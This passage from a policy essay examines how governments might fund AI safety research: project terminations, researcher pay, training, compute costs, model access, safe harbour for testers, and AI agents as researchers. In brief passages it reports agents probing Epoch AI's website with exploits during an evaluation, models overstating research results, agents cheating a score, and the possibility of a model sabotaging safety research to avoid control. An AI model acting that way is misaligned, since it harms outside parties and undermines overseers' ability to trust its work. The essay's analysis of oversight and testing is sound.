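A researcher also "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished", as Azoulay told MIT News. A funder that stops a project could pay salaries for another three months in return for a public account of what the team tried and why it didn't work. On a £3 million project with a team of ten, that might cost £250,000, and it would make public the kind of negative result that companies have little reason to publish.

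Politicians may treat a cancelled project as proof of waste, which tempts officials to let weak projects run to the end. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Don't Let Fear of Failure Stifle American Energy Innovation* recommends funding projects in stages, setting clear criteria for moving to the next stage, and explaining terminations openly. An agency will find terminations much easier to defend if it says at the outset that it expects to stop six projects in ten.

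## What do researchers need besides money?

However a government funds this research, recipients spend most of the money on specialists and computing time, both of which are scarce in 2026. Some projects also need a company's permission to study its models, which is also hard to get.

### When a bigger budget raises pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, and a new researcher takes years to train. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) argued that much of any increase in government funding therefore goes into higher pay for existing researchers. Using US wage data, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

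Suppose a budget consists entirely of pay. If the budget rises by a share *b* and pay rises by a share *w*, the amount of work changes by

(1 + *b*) / (1 + *w*) − 1

If the budget grows by 10% and pay rises by 3%, the amount of research work grows by about 6.8% (1.10 / 1.03 − 1). An official who expected 10% more work would have overestimated the effect by almost half, near the top of the 30–50% range that Goolsbee gives for how much conventional estimates overstate it. If nobody new could enter the field, pay would rise by the full 10% and the extra money would buy no extra work.

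When government funding raises researchers' pay, employers without a grant have to match it. *Rerouting the pork barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers, whose research costs rise when federal projects bid up the pay of electrical engineers. Similarly, a generous new AI safety programme could make UK AISI and the existing nonprofits more expensive to run.

The AI safety field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work. The true figures are probably higher because the count omits some organisations. By these estimates, the technical workforce grew by about 26% a year, while the donations that Longview advises on are on course to grow almost sixfold in 2026 alone.

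Universities are in the weakest position to compete on pay. Suppose a company pays a researcher $500,000 a year and a university pays $150,000. With $1.5 million, the university can employ ten people for a year at its own rate or three at the company's. Even the nonprofit Resolution doesn't try to match company equity. A public funder would probably do better to offer what companies often can't, such as the freedom to choose a research problem and the right to publish.

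### Training more people

The alternative is to increase the supply of researchers. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, criticised US policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. But a doctorate takes about five years, which is a long time in this field.

Short programmes are quicker. A typical one in 2026 paired early-career researchers with experienced mentors for a week in person and eight to ten weeks online, and gave them about $2,000 each for computing. These programmes suit people who can already code and run experiments, such as physicists and software engineers, better than complete beginners.

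The evidence on such programmes is thin. Organisers tend to report how many former participants now work in the field, but the people who apply already want to work in it. Suppose a place costs $30,000 and 70% of participants enter the field. If 50% would have done so anyway, each additional researcher costs $150,000. If 65% would have, the cost is $600,000. A funder could find out which figure is closer to the truth by tracking applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as Howell did with energy firms.

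Mentors are also scarce. A senior researcher who spends a day a week on trainees does a fifth less research, and the field makes up for the lost research only if some trainees stay. Training grants should pay for mentors' time as well as students' stipends.

### What an experiment costs to run

The poisoned-data experiment described earlier gives a sense of how much computing a university team might need. Training a model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The largest model in that experiment had 13 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, that comes to

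6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

An Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. One run would therefore take about 14,000 GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour), or $42,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, would take only 30 GPU-hours. Larger models also need more data, so the computation required rises with the square of model size.

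A single run proves little. Testing three amounts of poisoned data three times each would take nine runs of the large model and cost about $380,000.

British researchers can apply for time on public supercomputers. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three routes, and UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* says the smallest comes with no cash. For comparison, Harvard's Kempner Institute lends the university's academics up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days. The last column shows how many times each allocation could train the 13-billion-parameter model, ignoring differences between chips.

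| Source | Most that one project can get | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| British Gateway route | 10,000 GPU-hours | 0.7 |
| British Rapid Access route, for small and medium-sized organisations | 20,000 GPU-hours | 1.4 |
| Harvard's Kempner cluster | about 46,000 GPU-hours | 3.3 |
| British AI Open Access route | 1.4 million GPU-hours | about 100 |

Only the Open Access route could support the nine-run experiment. UKRI's *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU-hours in total, so five projects of the maximum size would have used most of them. The route prioritises fields such as nuclear fusion, materials and medical research. AI safety isn't on the list, so a safety team would have to argue that its work counts as AI-driven research. The simplest improvement would be to add safety to the list.

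The US equivalent, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), does name interpretability, security and trust among its priorities. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists five systems with a total of about 1,360 H100-class GPUs. The UK's Isambard-AI alone has 5,448 comparable chips, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. NAIRR has also relied on donations, such as the million GPU-hours that Voltage Park describes in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, but by January 2026 the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were paused.

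A proposal for computing time is under three pages and reviewers meet about once a month, but a decision can still take three months. Getting onto the machine can take up to three more weeks. A wait that long would use up more than a quarter of a 12-month project. NAIRR has added a start-up route for tests lasting up to three months, with a decision within two weeks. AI Forge avoids the wait by supplying computing with the grant.

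The government is now making NAIRR permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre. That money pays for coordination, a website and user support, but the GPUs have to come from elsewhere. In August, NSF announced another $100 million for state and regional computing hubs, which will serve every science that uses AI.

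One cluster, run by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is reserved for safety work. It has shrunk from the 256 GPUs described in *Compute cluster* to the 80 now listed in *CAIS Compute Cluster*, which are of an older type than the H100. According to the *New Project Approval Form*, the center particularly welcomes work on robustness and transparency and excludes anything that makes models more capable in general. A public cluster reserved for safety work would be useful even at a few hundred GPUs, because safety teams wouldn't have to compete with fusion and drug discovery researchers for computing time.

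GPU time doesn't help researchers study closed models, which run only on their owners' machines. One run of Paliskara and colleagues' benchmark for groups of agents uses 3.4 billion tokens, which would cost $17,000 at an assumed average of $5 per million tokens. Ten runs would cost more than employing a postdoctoral researcher for a year. A team doing work on this scale needs model credits, and NAIRR lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its providers.

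### Levels of access

Credits let a researcher query a model, which is the lowest level of access. Many projects governments want to fund need a higher level.

| What the researcher gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Attacks through prompts, tests of behaviour, replaying an agent's job |
| Full reasoning, probabilities of each token, and a version that doesn't change | Measuring whether reasoning stays readable, repeating an experiment later |
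| Permission to retrain the model | Finding suppressed abilities, testing whether safeguards survive tampering |
| Activations, and permission to change them | Probes, steering, tests for evaluation awareness |
| All parameters | Full accounts of how the network works |
| Training data, checkpoints and records of use | Tracing a behaviour to its cause, comparing test results with real failures |

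A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. A company could let an outsider retrain a model through a web service without showing any activations, and someone who has all of a model's parameters may still know nothing about its training data.

Some tests require enough access to retrain the model. If a model fails to explain how to make a weapon, a tester who can only ask questions can't tell whether it lacks the information or is withholding it. Thinking Machines Lab suggests training the model to provide the information. If it can do so after only a little training, it probably had the information already.

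Open-weight models give researchers most of these levels for free. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the White House plan, describes them as essential for academic research. These models work well for developing a method, such as a new probe, but they are a poor guide to how safe a particular closed product is because they lack its training history and monitoring software.

Researchers also need substantial computing hardware to work with the largest open models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Each machine in the Center for AI Safety's cluster has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so just loading the model would occupy two of the cluster's ten machines.

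### Permission to test

A researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour in a closed model may break the company's terms of service, which usually forbid trying to bypass safeguards. The company can close the account, which ends the project. It might also sue, and US law makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that doesn't stop a company from suing. It is unclear whether tricking a chatbot into deceiving someone counts as security research.

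In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" in which a company would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. The promise not to suspend accounts matters more day to day, because a company can suspend an account at no expense and without going to court. A government could require both promises from any company that sells it AI or joins a programme like AI Forge.

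A safe harbour for testers needs limits, since a test can harm people who never agreed to it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a report on three events in October 2026 in which AI agents probed Epoch's website and attempted exploits during an outside alignment evaluation. A safe harbour should cover a tester's actions on the company's model, but not anything the model then does to somebody else's website. It could reasonably require testers to show that their agents can't reach outside systems.

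### Keeping secrets while letting people in

Companies have two good reasons to refuse researchers deeper access. Anyone who stole a model's parameters could remove its safeguards, and a rival could learn from the training methods.

The second worry recently limited what the public could learn from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually extensive access to the company. The assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings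 depended on them, but readers still have to trust METR about the evidence they can't see.

Theft is the easier problem to solve. The researcher can send a program to the company, which runs it on the model and returns only the results. If the company releases at most 10 megabytes per project, copying a 1,000-gigabyte model would take 100,000 projects. Governments already handle confidential data this way, and NAIRR includes a secure environment where researchers can analyse federal records without taking them away.

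A size limit doesn't protect trade secrets, because a valuable training trick may fit in a paragraph, so the company has to trust the particular people it gives access to. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic promises to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. That could help answer questions about one company, but a doctoral student who has to publish a thesis can't base it on evidence the company may redact.

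A funder could make later publication of redacted details a condition of the partnership, since a detail that helps rivals in 2026 may be common knowledge by 2028. It could also have a second vetted team check the unredacted evidence, so that readers don't depend on one group's judgment. Both terms would be easier to negotiate before a grant starts than after an awkward result.

### Can AI systems do the research?

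If AI agents could do the work of the missing specialists, a funder would spend less on salaries and more on computing. Resolution is already planning for this, and Anthropic's September figures suggest it may not be far off. In August, Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) adds that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at once.

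The 26% figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and depends heavily on what counts as "leading". It also doesn't show which parts of the job AI can do. Epoch AI has split AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. A funder could learn more from those ratings about where people are still needed.

AI models have done worse in tests of open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

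In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, a generous computing budget and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. An agent can lead well-defined work inside a company whose staff have already decided what is worth trying, and still be poor at deciding that for itself. Agents may soon get better at this. In an Anthropic test at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% the following April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

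### What automated safety research has achieved

The clearest success so far came on a problem where results can be scored. Researchers have a weak model teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap recovered between the weak teacher's performance and what the strong model could do with perfect teaching. If the teacher gets 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, recovering 23% of the gap means reaching 64.6%. The Next Web reports that two human researchers at Anthropic recovered 23% of the gap in a week, while Claude agents recovered almost all of it.

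That is an impressive result on a real alignment problem, but the problem suited the agents because they could try an idea, see the score and try again. Many of the most pressing gaps have no such score. For example, nobody can tell an agent after each attempt whether its safety test will predict failures a year from now.

When agents try many ideas against one score, some ideas score well by luck. A test the agents have never seen would expose most of these, and it would also catch agents that had found a way to cheat, as the ones in the Hugging Face incident did.

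AI can help with some of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results about 20% of the time, and that 15 months later they had nearly solved the benchmark for this task. A funder could therefore require an independent rerun of every result at little cost. This catches invented numbers but not badly designed experiments, which give the same results when rerun.

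A model might also do poor safety research on purpose, if good research would lead to tighter control over it or its successors. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a careful funder would have a different company's model check the work, and have people plant errors to test the checker. Sabotage is less of a worry with formal proofs like those in ARIA's programme.

People will still have to judge whether a result matters. Suppose an attempt by an agent, like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study, costs $5,000. The $110,000 that employs a postdoctoral researcher for a year would pay for 22 attempts, and if an expert needs three days to assess each one, assessing them all would take 66 working days. A team that replaced all its researchers with agents would have nobody to do this, so a sensible first step is to move part of the salary budget to agents and see how much of their output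 passes expert review.

Moving money from salaries to computing would also ease Goolsbee's problem. A research agency can easily bid up the pay of 600 people, but it buys far too few chips to affect their price, even though chips are scarce too. Access to strong AI agents may be a harder constraint. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so the agents doing research at a university will usually be weaker than those at the companies whose models it studies.
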